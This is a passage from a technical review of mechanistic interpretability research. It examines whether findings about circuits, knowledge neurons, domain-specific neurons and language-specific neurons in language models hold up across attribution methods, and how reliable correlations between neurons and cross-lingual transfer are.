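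There is less evidence for the claim that the circuit shrinks, which requires comparing checkpoints. Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison with only one alternative score, the version that includes effects through later blocks, at two checkpoints of Pythia-1b. They measured the top 16 neurons' contribution as a share of the top 1,024's. With the original score, this share rose from 12% to 52% on the averaging test and from 18% to 65% on the swapping test. With the alternative, it rose from 11% to 55% and from 16% to 66%, respectively. The trend is almost the same even though the two lists of 1,024 neurons are mostly different.

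The integrated gradients result covers only the final checkpoint, so it supports the list of neurons but not the trend. The size of the smallest set also depends on how well the score ranks the neurons. If RelP were less accurate early in training, more of its top-ranked neurons would be needed to pass the tests, and the circuit would seem to shrink as the ranking improved. Both versions of RelP could share this flaw, so integrated gradients at step 2,000 would be a better check. Still, the fall from 555 to 31 is probably too large for ranking errors alone to explain.

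Another of the paper's conclusions doesn't depend on the attribution method. The attention head that carries the subject's number to the verb changes during training, from a head in layer 15 to one in layer 13. Pythia-1b has only 128 heads, so Yao and colleagues could intervene on every head directly instead of estimating its effect.

### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

The human brain uses largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models divide these abilities the same way. It used 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different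 answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =".

One study used attribution patching at the last token of the prompt to score every neuron in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It kept the top 0.1% for each task, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons. Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, which means they shared about 23% of their neurons. Two tasks from different domains had an overlap of 3.0%, which means they shared about 6%.

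Han and colleagues then patched the top neurons for one task while the model worked on another, using the neurons' activations from the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

The paper and its supplement test many other choices. The ratios below compare tasks within a domain with tasks in different domains, so 1 would mean no separation:

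| Choice | Values tried | Ratio for overlap | Ratio for accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | top 0.05%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% | 5.4, 4.3, 2.1, 1.4 | 12.9, 9.0, 4.7, 2.6 (one model) |
| Model | six models from four families | 3.5 to 5.9 | 6.1 to 12.3 |
| Type of ablation | alternative prompt, mean, zero | not applicable | above 1 in all four domains (one model) |
| Attribution method | attribution patching only | not tested | not tested |

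The separation therefore survives changes of threshold, model and ablation, but this study doesn't show whether it survives a change of attribution method. Han and colleagues justify attribution patching by its good results on a benchmark for methods that locate important components. Those results are a reason to trust the method in general, but they don't show that other methods would find the same separation.

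The separation between domains depends heavily on the threshold. At the top 5%, overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but this explains little of the decline in the ratio, which still falls from about 4.9 at the top 0.05% to 1.5 at the top 5% after correction with Kuncheva's index. The separation is therefore a property of the highest-ranked neurons, and lower-ranked neurons are shared by several domains.

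Even at the top 0.1%, tasks from different domains share far fewer neurons than tasks from the same domain, but far more than chance would produce. Their Jaccard overlap is 3.0%, sixty times the 0.05% expected by chance. If all the selected neurons came from the same third of the network, the overlap expected by chance would still be only about 0.15%.

The main ablation makes exactly the change whose effect attribution patching estimates, so trying other types of ablation is a useful check. Han and colleagues tried mean and zero ablation, which are more independent of the attribution method, in Qwen2.5-32B. For language, the loss within the domain was 19.6 points with the original ablation, 6.2 with mean ablation and 8.5 with zero ablation. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. Losses across domains were at most 1.3 points with either alternative, so the pattern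 of larger losses within a domain holds, but the effects are much smaller.

Of the four domains, social reasoning has the weakest result. Across the six models, patching the neurons of one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on tasks from other domains, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary and prompt formats, which could make their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2 small, an old model that can handle the language tasks but fails at reasoning. Its neurons separated language from the rest but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. They also grouped the tasks by prompt similarity. Groups based on neuron overlap matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.39 for the best measure of prompt similarity.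 Shared wording therefore explains some of the pattern but probably not all of it.

If another attribution method changed the result, it would most likely be by showing more overlap between domains. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation between two prompts, so a neuron that is equally active on both prompts gets a score of zero, even if the model needs it. A neuron that helps the model read any question would therefore never appear on a list. Gradient times activation would include such neurons for every task, so the domains would look less separate. Li and Subramani's two methods both use the difference between prompts, so their agreement on task-specific neurons doesn't rule out more overlap under another method.

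### How often a small group of neurons is enough

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* changes the attribution method more systematically. The study ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer for each prompt. It linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into "communities" of up to 128 neurons.

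Their main result is a coverage figure, the share of new prompts for which at least one community accounts for what some set of layers contributes to the prediction. A community has to pass three tests on the same prompt and the same layers:

- Removing the community changes the probabilities of the next token substantially.
- Removing all the other neurons in those layers hardly changes them.
- Removing all the neurons in those layers, including the community, changes them substantially.

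The last test excludes layers that make no difference to the prompt, because any community in those layers would pass the second test. Change is measured by KL divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another. A divergence of 0.7 or more counts as substantial, and 0.2 or less counts as small. The second and third tests leave in place a few "always on" neurons, which are among the highest-scoring on more than 20% of prompts.

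One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing the six gives a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and removing almost all of the other 86,010 neurons in the same six layers gives a median of only 0.053.

In the full experiment, coverage was 10.3%. The researchers then compared eight scores in a smaller experiment with one million prompts, keeping the tests the same. The gradient in the table is that of the log probability of the model's top prediction, unless the row names another quantity:

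| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the value vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
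| Baseline with shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Coverage falls below 3% without the gradient because activation alone doesn't show whether a neuron affects the prediction. Two neurons that respond strongly to text about football will often appear together in an activation ranking. But if neither affects the next-token prediction, removing them doesn't change it, and their community fails the first test. With only five places per layer, such neurons also displace less active ones that do influence the prediction. The researchers also use the score to choose test prompts, testing a community on a prompt only if at least one of its members is in that prompt's top five.

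The shuffled baseline randomly exchanges neurons within each layer among successful communities found with activation times gradient. This separates the benefit of finding influential neurons from the benefit of grouping them. Coverage drops from 9.94% to 2.91%, so most of the benefit depends on grouping the right neurons together. But 2.91% is still slightly more than any activation-only score achieves, so random groups of neurons chosen with gradients did about as well as carefully built groups chosen without them.

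Once a community has passed the three tests, the result no longer depends on the score used to find it, because none of the tests measures that score. The claim that six neurons can handle the choice after "an" would stand even if every other method ranked them low. The claim that small groups account for about a tenth of prompts is less robust. A poor score lowers the figure and a better one could raise it, so 10.3% is specific to this procedure. The experiment also compares the share of prompts covered, not which neurons each score selected, so the five gradient-based scores could have reached similar figures with different neurons.

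A separate check compares neuron lists from two methods. Earlier research identified neurons for addition in layer 18 by looking for directions in the model's activations that control the answer. The top 40 of that layer's 14,336 neurons by activation times gradient included 17 of the 28 neurons already identified for ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays. A random 40 would include fewer than one from either group on average.

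The "an" community also shows why a pattern can survive a change of list. The researchers tested every subset of its six neurons after removing all other neurons from the same layers, except the always-on ones. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six members, 0.06 to 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed. The neuron with the strongest effect is in layer 14, but the divergence was only about 0.2 with just the two members from layers 5 and 12. Two methods could therefore pick different members of this community, and researchers using either list would correctly conclude that a few neurons are enough.

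One community, which copies words from earlier in the text, is less redundant. Removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so an attribution method that missed that neuron would miss the copying mechanism.

### Facts and "knowledge neurons"

A localisation result can hold while its interpretation fails, as with the claim that a model stores each fact in a handful of neurons. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced this claim, arguing that a fact such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" is located in two to five neurons, mostly in the last layers, and that setting these to zero makes the correct answer less likely but leaves other predictions mostly intact.

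*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the original search to grammar. The search scores each neuron with integrated gradients, using the probability of the correct answer as the output and zero as the reference value. It keeps neurons that reach at least 20% of the highest score on a set share of prompts. That share starts at 70%, and the researchers raise or lower it in steps of five percentage points until between two and five neurons remain, so the small number is partly a product of the search.

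The formula also means that the zeroing test is not fully independent of the attribution scores. The formula changes one neuron at a time, so each neuron's score equals the effect of zeroing that neuron alone. Zeroing the selected neurons together and finding that the answer becomes less likely therefore mostly repeats the measurement that selected them, although it also shows their joint effect and how they affect other predictions.

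Niu and colleagues found that the search identifies neurons for grammar as clearly as it does for facts. In BERT, one neuron in layer 10 scored highly for the singular "this" and "that", and one in layer 9 for the plural "these" and "those". Setting such neurons to zero shifted the words' probabilities but had limited effect on which word the model preferred. They also found that the selected neurons reflect superficial cues, such as how often words occur together.

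They argue that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words follow which, and that these patterns aren't knowledge. They base part of this argument on tests of ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing weights in a feed-forward block. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete the reverse statement correctly, and an edit about "toothache" should also apply to "tooth pain". ROME's edits failed both kinds of test.

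Niu and colleagues changed the behaviour and the tests but kept the attribution method. The same search gave lists of neurons for grammar as short as those for facts, which undermines the inference from "a few neurons affect this answer" to "these neurons store this fact". Their results don't show that another method would select different neurons.

The claim about location is less stable. Niu and colleagues point out that Dai and colleagues place facts in the upper layers, while the ROME paper, which traced the effects of interventions, places them in the middle layers. The two studies differ in more than their attribution method, so the method may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

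Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compared eight scores that need neither gradients nor repeated runs of the model. They took trivia questions about languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months, selected ten neurons per question with each score, and set them to zero. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer:

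| Score used to select ten neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in the answer's log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Increase in the answer's probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log probability of the answer from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Activation divided by the answer's rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Inverse of the answer's rank | 5.8% | 18.1% |
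| Length of the value vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation × length of the value vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The answer's rank is its position when every word in the vocabulary is scored with the neuron's value vector. All the scores that take into account which word a neuron promotes find neurons that matter, while those based only on size don't. Activation times the length of the value vector also failed in the community experiment. The two comparisons suggest that a score must use some information about the output, although not necessarily a gradient. Removing the most active neurons made the correct answer slightly more likely, which Yu and Ananiadou suggest may be because these neurons promote competing words.

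The top three scores have similar effects but select neurons from different depths. In Llama-7B, the increase in probability selects neurons from layers 23 to 31, while the two scores based on log probability also select from layers 17 to 22. The two kinds of score can rank an early and a late neuron in opposite orders, because a small increase from a very low probability is a large increase in log probability. For example, an early neuron that raises the answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 0.0009 to the probability and 2.3 to its logarithm, while a late neuron that raises it from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.2 to the probability and 0.7 to its logarithm.

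All of these scores measure a neuron's direct effect on the output, so they tend to select neurons in late layers. Yu and Ananiadou also looked for "query neurons", which help to activate the neurons that produce the answer, and found them mainly in early and middle layers. Setting the top 1,000 query neurons to zero for each question reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for random neurons. The claim that factual neurons are in the late layers therefore holds only for neurons that promote the answer directly. Yu and Ananiadou leave a comparison with gradient-based and causal methods to future work.

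The claim that a few neurons can strongly affect a factual answer still holds, since removing ten neurons roughly halved the answer's probability in both models. The stronger claim, that each fact has its own small store of neurons, has less support. In the 2026 community study, an AI model classified 5,281 communities by function. It assigned 42.3% to common phrases and 19.5% to the suppression of particular words, but only 3.7% to retrieval and computation, a class that also includes arithmetic and copying. This resembles Niu and colleagues' view of feed-forward blocks as stores of word patterns.

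It isn't a direct test of the older claim, however. The procedure linked two neurons only if they appeared together on at least five prompts, and it classified a community only if that community accounted for at least ten new prompts. Neurons for a single fact could easily miss both thresholds. The study also examined only the last token of each prompt, but a model may retrieve a fact earlier, when it processes the name of the person or place.

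### What the surviving conclusions have in common

Claims about patterns hold up best for neurons near the top of the ranking, where the signal is strong compared with the differences between methods. A claim about 18 neurons in Pythia-1b is safer than one about the top 1,024. The same caution applies to Han and colleagues' domains, because another method would probably reorder the lower-ranked neurons most, which also show the least separation. Researchers who want a robust count should therefore report how quickly the effect accumulates as they add neurons, as Yao and colleagues did, instead of counting every neuron above a low threshold.

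These studies also use a contrast to remove what different inputs or answers have in common. Han and colleagues subtract activations on two prompts. Yao and colleagues' main score instead measures the gap between two verb forms, so a neuron that promotes "is" and "are" equally scores close to zero. This may be why their top 50 neurons stayed the same when they also subtracted activations. The community study's correction for how often each neuron appears has a similar effect. The successful scores for factual answers also contain a contrast, because a neuron that raises the logits of all words equally leaves their probabilities unchanged.

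Using a contrast makes methods agree, partly because it narrows the question. Two methods that contrast the same pair of prompts will both ignore the neurons those prompts share, so their agreement can't show that the model works without those neurons. The contrast also has to match the claim. The search for knowledge neurons compared an answer's probability with and without a neuron, which didn't test whether the result was specific to facts. Niu and colleagues tested that by comparing facts with grammar.

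The third common feature is a causal check on the selected group, which is most useful when it differs from the calculation that produced the scores. Such a check can show that a group of neurons is sufficient or necessary under particular conditions, whatever method selected it. It gives much weaker support to claims about neurons outside the group. Patching the top neurons for arithmetic can show that they matter little for grammar, but it can't show that the two tasks share no other important neurons. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the selection with a method that can find the neurons the first one misses.

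## Do correlations between neurons and capabilities depend on the method?

Researchers also use correlations between neurons and capabilities to explain why some models do better than others, or why a model does better in some languages than in others. The clearest example comes from research on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model learns a task in one language and then performs it in others.

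### Shared neurons and transfer in BLOOM

Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, asked whether transfer between languages improves as the languages come to share neurons. They studied training checkpoints of BLOOM, a model trained on 46 natural languages. After discarding duplicate files, they had six checkpoints of the version with 560 million parameters, eight of the 1.1 billion version and four of the 1.7 billion version.

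Their neurons are a layer's output dimensions, which number 1,024, 1,536 or 2,048 depending on the model's size. For each language and grammatical feature (number, gender and part of speech), they trained a linear probe on many random subsets of the dimensions, so that they could use a single probe to evaluate any subset. They then used a greedy search to pick the 50 dimensions that together best predicted the feature. They did this in layers 13 and 17 of 25, partly because the overlap between languages (the share of the 50 dimensions that two languages have in common) peaked there for number and gender in the finished 560-million-parameter model.

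To measure transfer, the researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on English examples and tested it in other languages. One task was natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), and the other was labelling parts of speech. They computed two kinds of correlation. The first has one point per checkpoint and compares average overlap with average performance. The second has one point per language at each checkpoint and compares a language's overlap with English to performance in that language. The table gives Pearson correlations, with p-values in brackets:

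| Model size | Checkpoints | Inference, averages | Inference, by language | Parts of speech, averages | Parts of speech, by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 6 | 0.81 (0.052) | 0.57 (<0.001) | 0.94 (0.005) | 0.61 (<0.001) |
| 1.1 billion | 8 | 0.80 (0.016) | 0.72 (<0.001) | 0.83 (0.011) | 0.64 (<0.001) |
| 1.7 billion | 4 | 0.40 (0.605) | 0.57 (0.001) | 0.26 (0.742) | 0.53 (<0.001) |

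The averages correlate strongly in the two smaller models. In the largest, the correlation is 0.40, but four points are too few to estimate it well, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.91 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues rely more on the correlations by language, which they describe as higher overall. In the two smaller models, these correlations are lower than those between the averages, although their p-values are smaller.

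Comparisons between model sizes need a correction for chance. Two random lists of 50 neurons would share 4.9% of their members in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest, so some of the smallest model's higher overlap comes from its narrower layers. Chance overlap doesn't affect the correlations in the table, because it is constant within each model size.

### Why points from one checkpoint are not independent

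The small p-values depend on how one counts observations. For natural language inference, they match a calculation with 42, 56 and 28 points, which is seven languages at each of six, eight and four checkpoints. That calculation treats the points as independent, but all seven languages at a checkpoint are tested on the same weights. If training has gone badly at a checkpoint, overlap and performance can drop in all seven languages at once, and the calculation counts one event seven times. Such a drop happened at one checkpoint in each of the two smaller models.

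If the seven languages always rose and fell together, the 1.1-billion-parameter model would supply eight independent observations instead of 56, and the p-value for its correlation of 0.72 would rise from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 0.04. For the smallest model, the p-value would rise from 0.0001 to 0.24. Languages do differ within a checkpoint, so the right values lie somewhere in between.

Checkpoints from one training run aren't independent of each other. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next would reduce this problem, and repeating the training run with other random seeds would help more.

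The correlations by language also mix the question of whether languages that share more neurons with English transfer better with the question of whether checkpoints with more sharing transfer better. Computing correlations across languages within each checkpoint, and across checkpoints within each language, would separate the two.

The probe itself could also produce part of the correlation. If a checkpoint hardly encodes grammatical number, the 50 neurons the probe selects will be close to random in every language, so overlap will fall towards chance. Such a checkpoint would probably do badly on the tasks too. Overlap could therefore reflect how well the model encodes grammar in general, even if shared neurons played no part in transfer.

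### How far a second method could move the correlation

Wang and colleagues used one probe throughout, so their results can't show whether another method would give the same correlation. There is, however, a mathematical limit on how much it could differ. Suppose that the first method's measure correlates with performance at r₁, and that the two methods' measures correlate with each other at r₁₂. The second method's correlation with performance must then lie within

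r₁·r₁₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₁₂²))

The formula follows from treating each variable as an arrow and the correlation between two variables as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If r₁ is 0.8, the first measure is 37° from performance. If r₁₂ is 0.36, the second measure is 69° from the first. The angle between the second measure and performance is then between 69 − 37 = 32° and 69 + 37 = 106°. The second measure's correlation with performance can therefore be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.85, so it could be negative or stronger than the first measure's.

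With r₁ fixed at 0.8, the range narrows slowly as the methods agree more:

| Correlation between the two measures (r₁₂) | Possible correlation of the second measure with performance |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 to 0.60 |
| 0.36 | −0.27 to 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 to 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.88 |

The middle of the range, r₁·r₁₂, is the second measure's correlation with performance if the two are related only through what the second measure shares with the first. For r₁₂ = 0.36, that is 0.29. The correlation is certain to be positive only if r₁₂ exceeds √(1 − r₁²), which is 0.6 here.

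Li and Subramani found an average correlation of 0.36 between the scores of RelP and EAP-IG, but using that value here would be a mistake because they calculated it across the components of a model. The formula needs the correlation across the checkpoints, models or languages in the original correlation, after each method's scores are reduced to one number per checkpoint, model or language.

Two methods can identify different neurons and still give similar comparisons between models. In Yao and colleagues' study of subject–verb agreement, two versions of RelP had mostly different neurons in their top 1,024, but both showed almost the same change between two checkpoints. Conversely, two methods with nearly identical lists can rank closely matched models differently.

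Across the BLOOM checkpoints, r₁₂ may well be high, because general improvement during training could raise both measures. Checking this would require a second set of neuron lists for the same 18 checkpoints, but no new fine-tuning, because the performance figures already exist.

### Measurement noise

A second method can also give a weaker correlation just because it is noisier. The standard formula is

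observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the neuron measure × reliability of the performance measure)

A neuron measure's reliability is the share of its variation between models that is real rather than random error. Suppose two attribution methods measure the same neuron property, its true correlation with performance is 0.85, and performance is measured without error. If the first method's measure has a reliability of 0.9, it will show a correlation of about 0.81. If the second's has a reliability of 0.4, it will show about 0.54. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the second method contradicts the first.

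In the two smaller BLOOM models, the correlations by language may be lower than those for averages partly because of noise. The overlap between two languages depends on only a few shared dimensions out of 50, and averaging over many pairs cancels much of the error. Differences in how hard the languages are would also lower the correlations by language.

Researchers can estimate reliability by running the method on two halves of the data and correlating the results across models. However, the formula is valid only if the error is unrelated to performance. A probe that chooses at random only in poor checkpoints violates this condition, and its errors can strengthen the correlation instead of weakening it.

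### How LAPE finds language neurons

For neurons tied to particular languages, there are at least published comparisons between methods. The most common method is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. It needs only text in several languages. For each neuron, it first computes pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which the activation is positive. It divides these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and takes the entropy of the result:

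LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

A low value means the neuron is active mainly in a few languages. With seven languages, a neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in every other language scores 0.75. If it is also active on 60% of Spanish tokens, it scores 1.03. A neuron equally active in all seven gets the maximum, 1.95.

Tang and colleagues use two thresholds to turn the scores into lists. They keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, considering only neurons whose activation probability in at least one language is above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities (0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B). They list each selected neuron under every language in which it passes this cutoff, so a "language-specific" neuron can belong to several languages, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes. In LLaMA-2 70B, the seven lists have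 about 34,500 entries for roughly 23,000 neurons, an average of about 1.5 languages per neuron.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes LAPE as highly dependent on its thresholds, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varies the share of neurons selected from 1% to 5%. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the set of languages matters too. For example, a neuron that responds to all Romance languages has low entropy in a set of seven mostly unrelated languages that includes French and Spanish, so it counts as shared by those two. If the set contained only French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, the same neuron would have the highest possible entropy and would not be selected for either language. The measured overlap between French and Spanish would then fall even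 though the model had not changed.

### Do related languages share more neurons?

Studies using quite different methods report that related languages share more neurons. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) tested three older models on 43 languages with the probe later used on BLOOM. On average, two languages shared about 20% of their top 50 dimensions, compared with the 5% to 7% expected by chance. Overlap was higher within a genus, such as the Baltic languages, than outside it. It also varied by feature. In XLM-R-large, 74% of language pairs overlapped statistically significantly for grammatical number, but only 5% did for mood.

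LAPE gives similar results. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese were the same. They also report that deactivating French neurons in LLaMA-2 70B made the model worse at predicting Spanish text but had limited effects on other languages, even when they selected up to 10% of neurons.

GPT-4's ratings of the quality of the model's written answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, support this less clearly. Deactivating French neurons lowered the rating for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, but deactivating Vietnamese neurons lowered it almost as far, to 2.49. The ratings for French are better evidence. Deactivating Spanish neurons lowered the French rating from 4.19 to 2.57, while deactivating the neurons of any other foreign language left it at 3.10 or higher.

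Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, selected neurons by the effect of deactivating them rather than by their activation. Their method, PLND, measures how much a layer's output changes without a given row or column of a weight matrix, and keeps the rows and columns that matter for every document in a language. The neurons selected for each language again overlapped more within language families. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) studies neurons that move a model's internal representation from one language's space towards another's, and reports that close languages partly share them.

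There are exceptions to the link between language similarity and shared neurons. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites earlier research in which similar languages did not always share many neurons in models like BLOOM. When Tang and colleagues replaced activation probability with average activation in the entropy formula, deactivating the Indonesian neurons interfered with the model's Spanish, although the two languages are unrelated.

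Languages may also share neurons because they share a writing system, rather than because they are related. Chinese and Japanese belong to different language families but share many characters, which Tang and colleagues suggest as the reason for their overlap. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE, argues in its title that the writing system matters more than linguistic structure. Most related languages in these studies share an alphabet and many word fragments, so different methods could find the same overlap while researchers mistake its cause.

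### A second method changes which languages share most

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) compares LAPE with DLN, a new method that uses the full range of activations. LAPE only registers whether an activation is positive, so it misses a neuron that is always positive but much stronger in Japanese, or one that is negative in every language but lowest in English. For each pair of languages, DLN measures the area shared by the neuron's two activation distributions. It then splits the languages into the two groups whose distributions overlap least, and assigns the neuron to the smaller group if that overlap is low enough. The neuron is called single-language if the group contains one language and multi-language if it contains several.

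In Llama-3.1-8B, with the same seven languages, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and DLN selected 2,972 single-language neurons. The two lists shared 989 neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.15, compared with about 30 expected by chance. They differ partly by definition, because LAPE's list includes neurons shared by several languages and this comparison leaves out DLN's multi-language neurons.

To test the lists, the researchers replaced the activations of a language's neurons with their average in the other languages. They measured the increase in prediction error (the negative log probability of the actual text), averaged over the seven languages:

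| Neurons | Number | Increase in the target language | Increase in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Selected only by DLN | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |
| Selected only by LAPE | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |

This test favors DLN because DLN selects neurons whose activations differ strongly between languages, so the test changes those activations by a large amount. When the researchers changed the activations of random neurons equally far, relative to their normal variation, the damage was only about 1% as large, so distance alone does not explain the result. They also report that setting activations to zero instead did not improve LAPE's results.

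LAPE and DLN support different conclusions about English. LAPE found 61 English neurons in this model, and replacing their activations did no measurable damage to English. Replacing the activations of DLN's English neurons raised the prediction error by 1.47. Between 63% and 72% of DLN's English neurons have a negative average activation on English text, so a method that counts positive activations can't recognise them as English neurons. A researcher who correlated the number of neurons per language with performance would get a very different value for English from each method.

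The pattern of sharing changes as well. The next table counts the neurons assigned to four groups of languages by DLN and by a variant of LAPE that also rewards a high activation probability:

| Languages | Variant of LAPE | DLN |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Japanese | 407 | 232 |
| French and Spanish | 467 | 129 |
| Indonesian and Vietnamese | 268 | 26 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese | 187 | 78 |

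The variant of LAPE assigns the most neurons to French and Spanish, while DLN assigns almost twice as many to Chinese and Japanese as to French and Spanish. The two columns correlate at 0.64. This correlation can serve as r₁₂ in the formula because it compares the methods across groups of languages. If the first column correlated with some measure of transfer at 0.8, the second could correlate with that measure anywhere from 0.06 to 0.97. Four groups are too few for a serious estimate, but the example shows how much a correlation with transfer could differ between two real methods.

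LAPE is also sensitive to which value is used as the activation. In a gated block, it normally uses the gate term, which is positive about 25% of the time. The neuron's actual output, the product of the gate and the linear term, is positive about half the time in every language, so the entropies are nearly equal and carry little information. With the product, LAPE's selectivity (the damage in the target language divided by the damage elsewhere) fell from 22.8 to 4.5, while DLN's fell from 273.7 to 193.9.

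### Do these neurons help transfer?

Researchers disagree much more about whether such neurons help a model transfer skills between languages. Wang and colleagues see their correlations as evidence that shared neurons help, and *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* gives its transfer neurons a central role. Mondal and colleagues got a negative result with two ways of selecting neurons.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English tasks and tested them in languages where models tend to do worse. During the test, they set the target language's neurons to typical values from Wikipedia text in that language, such as the mean or the 90th percentile. They selected the neurons with LAPE and with Activation Probability 90p, which counts how often a neuron's activation exceeds a high percentile rather than zero. Their formula for Activation Probability 90p takes the percentile from the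 same neuron and language, which would give every neuron a score of about 10%. Their written description refers instead to the overall distribution of activations, which makes more sense.

On natural language inference, no intervention improved accuracy by a full percentage point with either method. On question answering, the effects were larger and depended on the method. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the correct one exactly, with the neurons set to their mean:

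| Model and language | Unmodified | LAPE neurons | 90p neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 61 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 39 | 42 | 11 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 38 | 35 | 26 |
| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 47 | 24 | 46 |

A study that tested only Chinese in Llama 3.1 would have found severe damage with LAPE and an improvement with the other method. Mondal and colleagues attribute this difference to the two methods selecting largely different neurons. The damage with LAPE is less severe than it looks, because the score that gives credit for partly correct answers fell only from 77.5 to 62.8. Overall, these interventions don't reliably improve transfer with either method.

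Fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons in the feed-forward blocks didn't help, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. This is a weak test because the researchers also trained the attention layers, which may have been enough to learn the task.

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) extended the interventions to 18 languages and six models. Setting a language's LAPE neurons to high values changed average accuracy in that language by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Doing the same with another language's neurons lowered average accuracy in 17 of 18 cases, by up to 7.2 points. The paper also amplified neurons that are active in every sentence of a language, which generally made the models worse in both settings.

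Zhao and colleagues trained the neurons that PLND selects on 400 documents in a language, which raised performance by an average of 3.6% for languages with plenty of training data and 2.3% for those with little. But the model was tested in the same language it was trained on, so the gains show that training these neurons can improve performance in that language, not that the neurons transfer skills from English.

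The negative results therefore don't refute the BLOOM study. LAPE identifies neurons that respond to few languages, and such neurons are unlikely to carry a skill between languages. Wang and colleagues studied dimensions that encode the same grammatical feature in both languages. A direct test would intervene on these shared dimensions and measure whether this harms transfer more than it harms performance in English.

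### Overlap and linguistic distance in bilingual models

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, avoided some of these problems by training their own small models. Each model learned English and one of 15 other languages. Some models were trained on both languages from the start, while others were given English only after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 training steps, so that the first language had time to become dominant.

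The researchers then looked for units that respond more strongly to grammatical English sentences than to ungrammatical ones. They compared the two sets of activations with a t-test and kept the top 5% of units in each part of the model, covering both feed-forward neurons and attention units. For each pair of models, they compared the number of shared English grammar units with the syntactic distance between the models' first languages. The correlation should be negative, because models whose first languages are similar should process English in similar units.

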